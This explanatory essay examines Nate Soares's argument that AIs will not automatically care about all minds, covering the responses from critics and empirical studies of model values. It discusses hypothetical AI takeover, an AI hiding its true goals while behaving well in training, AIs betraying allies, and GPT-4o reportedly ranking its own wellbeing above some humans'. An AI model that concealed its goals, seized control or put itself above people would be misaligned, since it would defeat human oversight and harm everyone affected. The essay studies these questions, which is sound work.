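# Nate Soares's "Cosmopolitan values don't come free": would a misaligned AI make a future worth having?

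## What does the post claim?

"Cosmopolitan values don't come free" is an essay of about a thousand words, including two small stories, that Nate Soares published on 31 May 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum devoted to rationality and AI. Soares argues that the wish for all kinds of minds to flourish is a human value, and that an advanced AI will lack it unless someone works out how to build it in. The essay drew more than 80 comments, many of them about whether an AI that took over would care about humans enough to let them live, a question that Soares only implies.

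Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky the central figure of an AI safety community that has no single central argument, and note that he and Soares had recently published a book together. An outsider's summary, *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, reduces the institute's view of the risk to three steps: people will develop AI that is better than humans and pursues goals on its own, those goals will not match human goals closely enough, and some sort of doom will follow.

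The essay addresses the last of these steps. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended or would endorse on reflection. A superintelligence is an AI much better than humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and invention. A misaligned superintelligence would not obviously be a disaster, since its different goals might also be good.

Soares explained in the comments that he wrote the essay because, whenever he argued that AI needs aligning, people asked him why it should have our values rather than others, and what made the things humans care about so great. The questioners suspect him of carbon chauvinism, the view that only biological or human-like beings matter. Soares denies holding it. If weird artificial or alien minds fill the future with their own sort of fun, in ways he might struggle to understand, he would "consider that a win". In a companion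 piece posted two days earlier, he argued that sentient AIs would be people and that nobody should own them. By sentience he meant that there is somebody home, as there is in a human but not in a cartoon character with the same facial expressions.

The term "cosmopolitan" for this generous outlook predates Soares's essay. In *Cosmopolitan value*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky derives the word from "of the city of the cosmos" and describes an effort to step out of a parochial standpoint into a broader one. Holding cosmopolitan values, in the sense that matters here, means caring that minds of every kind, however alien, get to live well by their own standards. The article also imagines a reply to someone who suspects AI researchers of narrow sympathies. The speaker grew up on the same science fiction as the critic, with its friendly AIs and the carbon chauvinists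 who mistreat them, and would be glad of an intergalactic civilization of non-organic beings who appreciate their own daily lives. But the speaker objects that a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would build nothing of the kind. On this account, with which Soares agrees, the two sides share a view of how widely to extend concern and disagree about what the AI would do.

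### The Ant Queen's Horde

In the first parable, life from Earth has reached the stars and is having a lot of fun when it meets an alien swarm, the Ant Queen's Horde. The humans say they are happy to have brethren in the universe. The drones reply that they would like few things more than to murder the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but that the humans are too powerful, and they offer to trade instead.

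The humans ask whether the drones are sentient. A drone answers that the ant queen happens to be, and the translation machine signals that the drones don't see why the question matters. The humans ask why, then, she wants them dead. The drones say she wants to use their resources, and they bill the humans for the answer. When the humans ask whether it isn't the nature of sentient life to respect all other sentient life, the drones reply, "No, that's a you thing".

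Soares mentions that these humans grew up on *Ender's Game*, though he writes the title in a simple cipher to avoid spoiling the plot. In the novel, insect-like aliens kill humans without realizing that each one is sentient, and are horrified when they find out. Learning the truth corrects their mistake, but it wouldn't change the Ant Queen, who can know everything about human minds and still want the resources. The fact that someone else has wants gives her no reason to do anything about them, so she behaves well only while humans remain strong.

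### The engineers and the puppet shows

In the second parable, two engineers are turning up the computing power on a next-token predictor, a system that learns to guess the next fragment of a text, as language models do. One doubts that the AI will be monomaniacal. The other answers that humans already look monomaniacal to a squiggle maximizer, an imagined AI that turns all resources into one pattern that is worthless to anyone else. Humans would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations and never think to use a spare one for squiggles. The lives in those galaxies look different to us but about the same to the squiggle maximizer.

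The first engineer concedes the point but says that surely the AI's values will at least not be simple, "which is good news, because I value complexity". Then an egg timer dings and the predictor becomes a superintelligence. It burns every human for fuel, then the biosphere, and strips the sun of its hydrogen. It spreads outward at close to the speed of light, taking apart other stars, including those of young alien civilizations.

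The AI uses these resources to build galaxies of puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances whose exaggerated features satisfy abstract drives it picked up in training. Nobody watches the shows. The AI never had feelings, and long ago it had self-replicating probes dismantle it, because keeping itself around to enjoy the shows was not the most efficient way to get more of them. The shows are still complex, since no two utterances are alike and many depend chaotically on the puppets' surroundings. Soares asks whether this complexity makes the story a very happy one.

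The engineers' two hopes fail for different reasons. A civilization devoted without limit to flourishing lives also looks monomaniacal from the right distance, so being monomaniacal is not in itself a defect. Complexity alone doesn't make something good, because many complicated things are ones nobody has any reason to want. Soares later said he deliberately made the egg timer a blatant caricature to signal that he was not arguing about how fast AI will advance.

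### Ice cream and the empty gallery

After the parables, Soares illustrates his point with ice cream. He prefers vanilla to chocolate. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and wants alien minds to feel alien satisfaction when their alien desires are fulfilled. He has no interest in giving an AI the first, selfish desire, but he wants it to share the second, inclusive one. He thinks much of the disagreement comes from each side misunderstanding the other. Others think he is demanding an AI that likes vanilla, while he thinks they are assuming that an AI will automatically acquire the inclusive desire, which is just as specific to humans as the taste for vanilla.

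That last claim is central to the essay. Even a value that concerns everyone may be held by only some minds. We may think fondly of the ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her think fondly of us. Soares writes that the cosmopolitan dream is "written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars". One commenter shared Soares's tastes but doubted that they differ in kind from a preference for vanilla, calling them only "a few degrees more meta". Soares could accept most of that, because his worry requires only that a mind can lack cosmopolitan values, just as it can lack a taste for vanilla.

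Soares ends by comparing an empty art gallery with one that has a person in it to appreciate the art. He thinks the two are very different, and he would be "stoked" if humans created AIs that could make that difference. He would be "absolutely thrilled" by AIs that also cared, as we do, about sentient beings everywhere and their weird desires, but he doesn't think we are on track for that.

### The argument, step by step

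Put in order, the essay comes to this:

1. A future full of strange minds having strange fun would count as a win.
2. That judgment is itself a human value.
3. Neither intelligence nor sentience brings the value along with it.
4. Complex goals are no substitute for it.
5. AI development as it now stands is not on track to instill it.
6. So the default future is desolate.

In the first step, Soares reports what he wants, and readers can only compare it with what they want themselves. One commenter supported human-centric carbon chauvinism and asked why selfish desires should matter less than inclusive ones. Such a reader still has no reason to feel reassured, because an AI that fails to learn broad human values is unlikely to have learned that reader's private ones.

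The Ant Queen gives limited support to steps 2 and 3. She is sentient, her people can travel through space and bargain, and nothing about her is incoherent. That is enough to rebut the claim that a clever or sentient mind *must* come to care about others. But Soares invented her for this purpose, so she can't show how many minds are like her. Another commenter made this point by editing one of his sentences to say that the values "aren't necessarily universally compelling" and are "possibly only our values". When asked what he meant, Soares said the title means that cosmopolitan values are an aspect of human values and are not universally compelling. This allows for aliens or AIs that happen to share them.

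Step 4 is better supported. The engineer relies on the general rule that complex results are worth having, and one good counterexample is enough to refute it. Anyone who agrees that the puppet shows are worthless has to give up the rule.

Soares gives step 5 one sentence and no evidence. The engineers are careless because he wrote them that way, which isn't evidence about real engineers. Yet most of the argument depends on this step, which has to get from "an AI need not care" to "the AIs that people are building will not care". MIRI has reasons for believing it, but Soares leaves them out. He says that he is stating a position and won't spend much time arguing for it, because he hopes to get past the stage where people take him for a carbon chauvinist. For the reasoning, he refers readers to the metaethics sequence on LessWrong, a series of posts by Yudkowsky on what moral judgments are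 about.

The last step also depends on an AI takeover, a premise missing from the list. An AI without cosmopolitan values makes the future desolate only if AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes and so get to decide the future. In the parable, the takeover happens when the egg timer dings. In a footnote, Soares limits the conclusion to the region that life from Earth seems likely to influence, a sphere on the order of a billion light-years. Beyond it, there may be distant aliens who will do something delightful with their share of the universe, but he still thinks it worth making sure that the resources within Earth's reach go toward fun, love, beauty and wonder.

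One critic immediately questioned the word "free" in the title, granting that cosmopolitan values probably don't come literally free but saying it is hard to rule out that they come quite easily. Soares replied that he was not using the modest claim that they don't come free to imply a bolder one about how hard they are to get. The modest claim still matters a good deal to him. He wrote that he would be much more in favor of speeding AI up if he believed AIs would naturally have such values, and he named the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson as people who, in his view, assume too much on this point.

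### Three claims in one story

In the story, the engineers' AI does not value anyone else's flourishing, has no experiences of its own, and kills everyone. These are separate claims, and any of them could be true while the other two were false. They feel like one catastrophe because the story presents them together.

The Ant Queen, as the humans meet her, is a case of indifference alone. She does not care how anybody else fares, but she is sentient, and she kills no one who can fight back. An AI could also lack experience without being indifferent or killing anyone. If its one goal were for sentient creatures to thrive, and it pursued that goal well, the future would be full of thriving creatures, and it would hardly matter that the AI was not sentient itself. Killing is also possible without the other two, since a sentient AI that wished everyone well could still wipe everyone out by accident,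 for example in a war with a rival.

The claims support different parts of the conclusion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano remarked in the comments that much of the story's horror comes from the killing. He disputes that part of the story but accepts that cosmopolitan values do not come free. The desolation depends heavily on the absence of experience. If a sentient AI killed everyone and then spent billions of years enjoying itself in ways no human could follow, it would have committed a monstrous crime, but the universe would still contain something of worth by the standard Soares sets in his first step.

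Soares hints at why he expects the emptier outcome. An AI that places no value on experience will keep it only while it is useful for something else, and the AI in the parable finds that it can make more puppet shows without experience. Such indifference could therefore lead to an empty future, provided that a mind can drop experience without losing any of its abilities. Soares does not argue that it can, and in the companion piece he had ruled questions about the nature of sentience off-topic.

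Matthew Barnett expects the opposite. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He defends giving them legal standing and some control of the future from a cosmopolitan moral perspective, much as he would give some control to human children who don't share his exact values. Barnett and Soares could both hold cosmopolitan values and still want nearly opposite policies, because they expect different kinds of AI.

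## What reasons does MIRI give, and what does it conclude?

MIRI expects AIs to lack cosmopolitan values because of two claims it makes, one about which minds are possible and one about how training shapes the minds it produces.

### Intelligence and goals

The claim about possible minds is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formalized it in "The Superintelligent Will", according to *General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper that defends a slightly narrower version. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form holds that if a goal is feasible to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings, and that it faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal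 itself.

To make the strong form plausible, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many, and we would still remember to eat and plan ahead. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same practical questions and can answer them just as well. The thesis doesn't cover goals that nobody could pursue even for pay, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

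Yudkowsky argues that high intelligence would not lead a paperclip maximizer to find paperclips pointless and choose something better. He compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want people to die. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become kind, because a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips. It might predict perfectly what humans will say about right and wrong without being motivated to do what is right. The argument doesn't require morality to be relative, as Yudkowsky himself says, but it does rule out the view that understanding what is right must motivate every mind. Some philosophers define intelligence to include having reasonable goals. Yudkowsky replies that a new definition would leave the machine exactly as powerful as before.

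The thesis is only about which minds can exist, not how likely they are. It allows for kind superintelligences as well as paperclip maximizers, and Yudkowsky intends this, since he also uses it to show that a nice AI is possible. *Complexity of value*, an online explainer, says that if the right goal were simple to write down, building a good AI might not be especially hard, even if paperclip maximizers are possible. The pessimistic case therefore also depends on the claim that what we want is complicated, and on a reason why training would miss it.

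### Beliefs and goals under training

An AI that is wrong about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and the flawed reasoning behind the mistake will probably cause errors in economics too. Learning to succeed at hard tasks therefore pushes the AI toward true beliefs on many subjects at once. A wrong goal doesn't cause such failures, since an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can predict eclipses as well as one that does.

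The complexity of human values makes this worse. An AI that reasons well can work out the state of the world economy from a few basics, but reasoning well doesn't give it a complicated goal in the same way.

Defenders of the argument illustrate it with developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamond. Suppose the AI instead wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamond is currently the best way to do that. It will behave just like an AI that values diamond, so training can't favor one over the other. Getting better at one Atari game tends to make the AI better at others, but doesn't make it value diamond more. And if it has acquired half the goal, such as valuing carbon atoms, there is no pressure on it to acquire the other half.

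One critic replied that training supplies the missing correction. Developers choose what to reward, so penalizing an AI for cruelty corrects it as firmly as penalizing it for bad arithmetic. Feedback can also fill in half-learned values. If a model has learned not to lie, and developers then penalize it for refusing to lie to Nazis, it learns the exception.

The critic is right that partial values can grow into fuller ones when somebody gives feedback. But the reply doesn't address the AI that secretly wants digits of pi and behaves perfectly, because people can only give feedback on its behavior. They also can't correct an AI after it has destroyed the world. There is still a weaker asymmetry, because an AI's beliefs continue to be tested against the world when no teacher is present, while its goals are corrected only as far as people can judge its behavior. How much that matters depends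 on whether an AI trained to act kindly usually becomes kind, which the argument can't settle from first principles.

MIRI expects that a misaligned AI usually won't make a future worth having. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to AI risk, closely echoes Soares's title in saying that "[d]ocility and goal agreement don't come for free with high capability levels." MIRI argues that developers grow modern AIs instead of designing them, and have no method for giving a system a particular goal or checking that it has that goal. In MIRI's analogy, training a tiger not to eat you does not make it share your wish to thrive. MIRI's main precedent is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them craving sweet and fatty food. That craving once tracked good nutrition and now leads people to junk food.

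MIRI concedes that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both tend to find barely adequate solutions first. Evolution shows that a selection process can produce goals that later diverge from what the process selects for. It is weaker evidence of how far an AI's goals will diverge, because people can inspect the results during training and choose what to reward next, which no one did during evolution.

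### Letting go of the steering wheel

Long before Soares's essay, Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals will contain "almost nothing of worth", even by the standards of someone trying to be as open-minded as possible. Like Soares, he would welcome a galaxy of alien minds, but he rejects the hope that the future might still be strange and wonderful if developers fail to instill the goals they intended.

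Yudkowsky's evidence is a set of imagined minds that resemble ours but lack something important. One has almost all human values but no boredom, so it replays a single ideal experience until the end of time. Another wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences at all, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure that this last mind is possible.

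Any intelligent agent has to try new things to avoid missing better options, but Yudkowsky argues that a typical goal-seeking agent would explore only as much as is efficient, then repeat the best option it had found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk that evolution left in us. He compares handing over the future without passing on that quirk and others like it to letting go of a steering wheel and crashing, because nothing would remain that would work to bring them back.

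These cases show that losing one value can ruin a future, provided the mind pursues its remaining goals without limit and nobody else has a say. They don't show how likely such a loss is. Yudkowsky says the full defense rests on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, and he doesn't attempt it in the essay. In his later entry on cosmopolitan value, he predicts that agents with *random* goals would not achieve even a tiny fraction of the value within reach. But AI training uses human writing and human judgments rather than picking goals at random, so the prediction applies to trained AIs only if the argument about beliefs and goals holds.

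### Soares's estimates

In October 2022, seven months before the essay on cosmopolitan values, Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures for the part of the universe within Earth's reach into seven bins, according to how good or bad they thought each would be.

| Outcome | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations |
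| Pretty Good | Worse again, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

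Soares then compares four scenarios by how good a future each would produce. He expects a superintelligence that humans have aligned to do drastically better than humans who never build one. He finds it plausible, though much harder to predict, that those unaided humans would do drastically better than a random alien species arriving with its own superintelligence. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence built by humans would probably do drastically worse than the random aliens.

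If humans never build superintelligence, Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by an alien species does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. He expects other civilizations to exist because humanity seems to have appeared early in cosmic history, which would make sense if expansionist civilizations soon claim all the resources and leave none for latecomers. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

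Soares was highly confident that a misaligned superintelligence would lead to Unconscious Meh, the category that would include the puppet shows in his later parable. A commenter found this surprising and gave 60% to that outcome, 10% to Conscious Meh and 30% to Weak Dystopia. The commenter argued that developers often train AIs on targets close to human concerns, such as predicting what people will do, and that pushing an almost-right target to extremes could produce something worse than nothing.

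Soares calls his figures "ass numbers". They are rough and unstable, aren't based on a quantitative model, and might change if he spent more minutes thinking about them. He published them because they are more informative than words like "likely". They make clear how he ranks his fears, but they aren't independent evidence for his view of misaligned AI, because he derived them from that view.

### Whose values?

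If human values have to shape the future, someone has to decide which ones, and the people who build the AI are the obvious candidates. When Soares addressed this in another 2022 essay, he thought that some small group would probably have to perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step taken with an early AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. But he also thought it morally imperative that this group not decide how the future goes. After ending the emergency, it should leave that decision to a process that lets morality keep developing. We would think it a tragedy if the ancient Romans had locked in their morals forever, and our descendants could think the same if we locked in ours.

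MIRI's writers have in mind a process called extrapolated volition, which asks what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more who they wished to be. An AI built on this plan would work out where human values lead on reflection and act on that, rather than on people's current opinions. Yudkowsky's proposal gives every living human equal weight as a starting point. The idea also explains how a human standard could value alien civilizations. Yudkowsky says that a civilization that seems bizarre to us may turn out to be no less valuable than our own once we understand what goes on there.

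Commenters objected that no neutral procedure exists, because there are many ways to extrapolate a person's values, most of them bad, and whoever picks one influences the result. A defender of the essay replied that Soares wanted only a procedure that doesn't favor the operators' present opinions over everyone else's, not one that is neutral between humans and termites. The defender thereby answers the charge of incoherence but concedes that choosing a procedure is itself a moral choice. Soares expects nearly the same result whether the extrapolation starts from him alone or from all humanity, because he already cares about fairness and other people's freedom to choose. One reader pointed out that these sound like his present values, whereas extrapolation is supposed to reach conclusions nobody can foresee.

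Another commenter distrusted the people involved more than their philosophy, noting that most groups who have seized power for everyone's good have abused it horribly. Soares replied that the researchers he knows take egalitarianism and concern for future minds for granted. That is a weak safeguard for a plan that would briefly give those researchers, or whoever commands them, absolute power.

### The limits of tolerance

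Yudkowsky and Soares return to the theme in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Their answer begins "We do!" They reprint the parable of the engineers, with titanium cubes in place of squiggles, and respond to people who have welcomed the thought of AI replacing humanity.

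It also addresses a puzzle that the 2023 essay didn't. If being cosmopolitan means respecting values very different from one's own, it seems odd for a cosmopolitan to reject most of the goals that a superintelligence might have. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. If one of them got a head start, it would probably take the resources around it and leave no room for any other civilization, including tolerant ones. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", meaning that anyone who wants a varied future can't hand control of it to a mind that would make everything the same.

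MIRI would deny power to a mind with no interest in variety or sentience, but it doesn't object to such a mind existing. It thinks that creating such beings in some distant future, with guardrails in place, might even add something to the world. The argument depends on one mind getting far enough ahead to dominate. Among many minds of similar strength, an intolerant one would have to bargain, as the Ant Queen does.

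### Back off now, build later

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence someday. Soares wrote in 2022 that giving it up permanently would be a catastrophically bad idea, because superintelligence offers the best chance of turning the universe's resources into flourishing lives. They also reject a future locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans. They advise backing off for the foreseeable future and using the time to understand much better what we would be making.

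In 2022, the most promising way Soares knew to keep dangerous AI from spreading was to use one of the first powerful AIs to stop it, and he considered a single global project unattainable. By 2025, MIRI was instead calling for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people can align it, which MIRI thinks could take several generations of researchers. As a step toward the ban, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to monitored sites and agreeing in advance on who can order a shutdown. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. Soares, by then MIRI's president, also argued for an international ban in a September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*.

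Although the two authors discuss alien minds carefully, they say the topic doesn't seem important for the book's core argument. They note that most people don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends. That danger would be the same even if the AI then filled the galaxies with joy. The supplement is for readers who might accept human extinction in exchange for a richer universe. The authors argue that rushing ahead would probably lead to extinction and leave a wasteland instead.

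## Could an AI come to hold such values anyway, or be a worthy successor without them?

MIRI expects AIs to lack cosmopolitan values because training doesn't reliably produce them. Some critics reply that such values could arise unplanned. Others argue that AIs could deserve to inherit the future even without these values.

### Would reflection lead there?

One commenter on Soares's essay hoped that any AI able to reflect on its goals would settle on maximizing the positive experiences of sentient beings. On this view, humans care about good experiences partly because of evolution, but also because such experiences are the only thing inherently worth pursuing, which a mind with no other goals would see.

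But a trained AI already has goals of some kind, and it will use them to judge where its reflection is leading. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting that reflection won't make values converge, which is that a mind that thinks its goals through can settle on any of many consistent sets of goals.

Carlsmith asks why this should be true only of AIs. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. At the extreme, one group wants a universe of bliss and the other an empty one, even though they have the same kind of brain and read the same blogs. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the endlessly repeated perfect experience that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. If small differences in values are fatal after enough reflection, most humans would ruin the future by one another's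 standards. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. This weakens the claim that a good future requires a near-exact copy of one's own values, though it doesn't show that reflection makes every mind kind.

### Cooperation that pays

Humans may care about strangers because our ancestors lived among many others of similar strength and benefited from helping them. Another commenter suggested that developers could reproduce this by training AIs together in settings that reward cooperation. The AIs might then come to value cooperation for its own sake.

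The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a fuller case in a talk in December 2025. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, because a group that cooperates is much stronger than individuals who don't. People can't calculate the consequences of every theft or betrayal, so societies condense the lessons into rules and teach them as values. Competing AIs might do the same, and even reinvent something like liberalism. Millidge said this would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, because it would have little need of allies, or if an AI had enough computing power to keep working out the best moment to betray its partners.

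Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied that cooperating because it is useful is different from caring, even when the cooperation has become a habit. As a child, he learned to get around by asking his parents to drive him, and he dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. An AI that cooperates out of habit might take a little longer to betray its allies than one that calculates, but it would still betray them once the situation changed. Byrnes argued that real friendship has to be something the agent wants for its own sake.

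Byrnes also recalled Yudkowsky's objection to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had thought that an AI driven to compress its sensory data would do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could do better at compression by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. Art and science help with compression, but they are far from the best way to achieve it. Friendship may likewise help an agent compete but be far from the best way to succeed.

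Human friendship shows that selection can turn a useful behavior into something people want for itself. It's uncertain whether AI training would do the same. Good behavior during training wouldn't settle the question, because an AI that values cooperation for itself and one that cooperates only as a means to other goals would act the same way as long as cooperation is useful. Machines could also develop trust and affection for one another without extending them to humans, or to anything sentient. One participant compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world containing only corporations would be dead.

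### Plural minds and bargains

An advanced AI might consist of many specialist parts that compete and cooperate, as firms do in an economy. A commenter suggested that such a system could adopt its own plurality as a goal. The commenter concluded that if this is the simplest way to build advanced AI, cosmopolitanism is basically free after all.

An arrangement like that protects its members. In Byrnes's example, a mind that wants paperclips and has 99% of the bargaining power might merge with one that wants staples, and the merged mind would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. It would have more than one value, but it would still give no weight to a creature that had no bargaining power.

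Agents who have to deal with one another might also adopt universal rules for game-theoretic reasons, even if they don't value concern for everyone. Bostrom speculates along related lines that a "cosmic host" of powerful civilizations or other beings might share norms that a superintelligence would have reason to follow. But bargaining produces norms only among parties who can help or hurt one another, so the rules of the Ant Queen's trade with humans would do nothing for a weaker species.

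### Not free, but how cheap?

None of these routes guarantees cosmopolitan values, which is enough to support Soares's title. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was the critic who accepted the title but thought the values might still be easy to achieve. He also felt that the essay argued against weak opponents on an issue where he disagreed with Soares, which made it hard to engage with and might confuse readers who thought Soares spoke for the whole field.

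Soares's reply, that he was defending only "not free", clears up what the title means. But he also says in the essay that AI development is not on track to instill these values, and whether that is true depends on how much effort instilling them takes. If a modest effort would be enough, AI companies might make it, or might already be making it by accident.

### What current models seem to value

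In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured which outcomes language models favor. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then gave the outcomes the utility scores that best predicted the models' choices. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time.

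To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each group of people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, U is their utility to the model, and a and b are constants for that group. The curves show how many lives in one country the model values as much as one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. A cosmopolitan would not weigh lives by nationality, but a squiggle maximizer would have no stable preference about whose lives to save, except when saving them led to more squiggles.

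Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that take the use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classed 86% as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. Their judgments followed Western custom, and they condemned 49% of the statements about fur but 28% of those about meat. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21%, which counts against the hope that smarter minds become more inclusive on their own.

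Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models tests that psychologists use on people. The models expressed slightly less speciesism than people do, but they more often chose to save one human over several animals. When the test described a human and an animal as equally capable, the models favored neither species. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models give more weight to mental capacity than to species.

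Models may simply absorb the circle of concern in the text they learn from, including its gaps, which would explain much of this. Mazeika and colleagues likewise suspect that overlapping training data explains why the preferences of large models grow more alike. If so, models pick up some concern for others from human writing with almost no extra work, but concern for minds of every kind, which is much rarer in that writing, would take more.

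Two studies give some evidence of how well such work lasts. Mazeika and colleagues altered a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers took a model already trained in compassion for animals and trained it further to be helpful. Its score fell by 25.5 percentage points on an English test of moral reasoning that covers unfamiliar beings and the welfare of AIs. When the researchers added questions in Malay and Hindi, the kind of further training no longer made a difference, so the loss may be limited to English.

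### Understanding a value and holding it

A model can describe cosmopolitan values accurately without being moved by them, just as a historian can explain a religion without believing it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked models what a good answer to each of 100 moral cases should take into account, and the best models captured 89% of the considerations that humans had listed. This is strong evidence that the models understand what people care about, but weak evidence that they are motivated by it, since a model would also need that understanding to deceive people.

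Choices are better evidence, though a model gives up nothing by picking A or B. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier tests of how models regard animals score only written answers, and don't measure whether any concern affects what a model does when it has tools. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' measured preferences and their behavior. Qwen3.5 9B rated saving two humans above saving sixty orcas, but such a rating may have little effect on what the model does. Preferences also shift with the setting, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which compares 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues across five contexts in which people might use a model.

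The results are even weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would come from different training, would probably recognize a test, and would have options that no present model has, such as taking over. Today's tests can show whether current methods give current models a broad concern for others, but not whether that concern would last once nobody could correct the AI.

### The successor view

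Some people would accept AIs as humanity's heirs whether or not the AIs share our values. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than fear it. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of treating digital life as inferior merely because it is made of silicon. Robin Hanson objects that people who worry about AI cast it as an alien "other" and seek too much control over the values of the future. In Carlsmith's version of Hanson's challenge, future humans will probably also have values unlike ours, so it is unclear why the same change should be intolerable when AIs cause it.

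Christiano thought that Soares either didn't understand such people well or wasn't engaging with the important parts of their view. In its best form, as Christiano summarized it, the view is that humans and AIs probably want different things, and that by human standards it would be better if humans decided the future. But we shouldn't be willing to make huge sacrifices for that, or try to keep AIs as slaves forever to ensure that the future follows human values. If our places had been reversed, we wouldn't have wanted our makers to do that to us. We have also benefited from earlier losses of control, as our values replaced our ancestors' in ways they would sometimes have regretted.

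This argument is about what humans owe to the minds they create. It doesn't require AIs to be cosmopolitan, and it allows that handing over to them may make the future worse. When Christiano asked him, Sutton agreed that, all else equal, handing over to uploaded human minds would be better than handing over to AIs. In Christiano's account, Sutton finds the safety community's plan morally horrifying because he expects it to be, in practice, an attempt at a slave society. Soares had thought Sutton was relying on cosmopolitan values being compelling to every mind. He called Christiano's summary fine and acknowledged that his own picture had left out the reversed-places argument.

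Soares added that he wrote the puppet-show parable as a fairly direct response to one part of this view, the expectation that AI goals will be alien but as rich and varied as ours. Christiano replied that the parable is persuasive because the AI's goals sound silly and it kills everyone. The parable shows that strange and complicated goals can leave the universe empty. But Soares stipulates that the AI has no feelings and that nobody watches the shows, so the parable gives readers who expect real AIs to have experiences no reason to change their minds. It also doesn't address the case where the reversed-places argument is strongest, a sentient AI that has its own interests and kills no one.

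The comparison with our ancestors is weaker because they lost control to other humans with the same basic emotions, and the step from human to AI values could be much larger. People could also avoid both slavery and a handover by declining to build such minds until they understand them better, as MIRI proposes. Christiano thought Sutton might consider stagnation much worse than a handover, but he hadn't heard Sutton's view on that.

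### How far should tolerance go?

In another essay in the series, Carlsmith argues that talk of AIs with "different values" conflates two dangers. AIs might kill people and take their property, or they might gain power peacefully and spend the universe's resources on things we find worthless. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who mainly want to make paperclips, and argues that a liberal society should tolerate them as it tolerates stamp collectors.

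Carlsmith then supposes that the sect is smarter and better organized than everyone else. It comes to control most of the future's resources through fair dealing, while the rest of us live safely in very large backyards. He would still consider it a catastrophic waste to turn almost everything within reach into paperclips. But the sect has robbed nobody, and he doesn't think wanting a different use for distant galaxies justifies the kind of force people may use against an invader.

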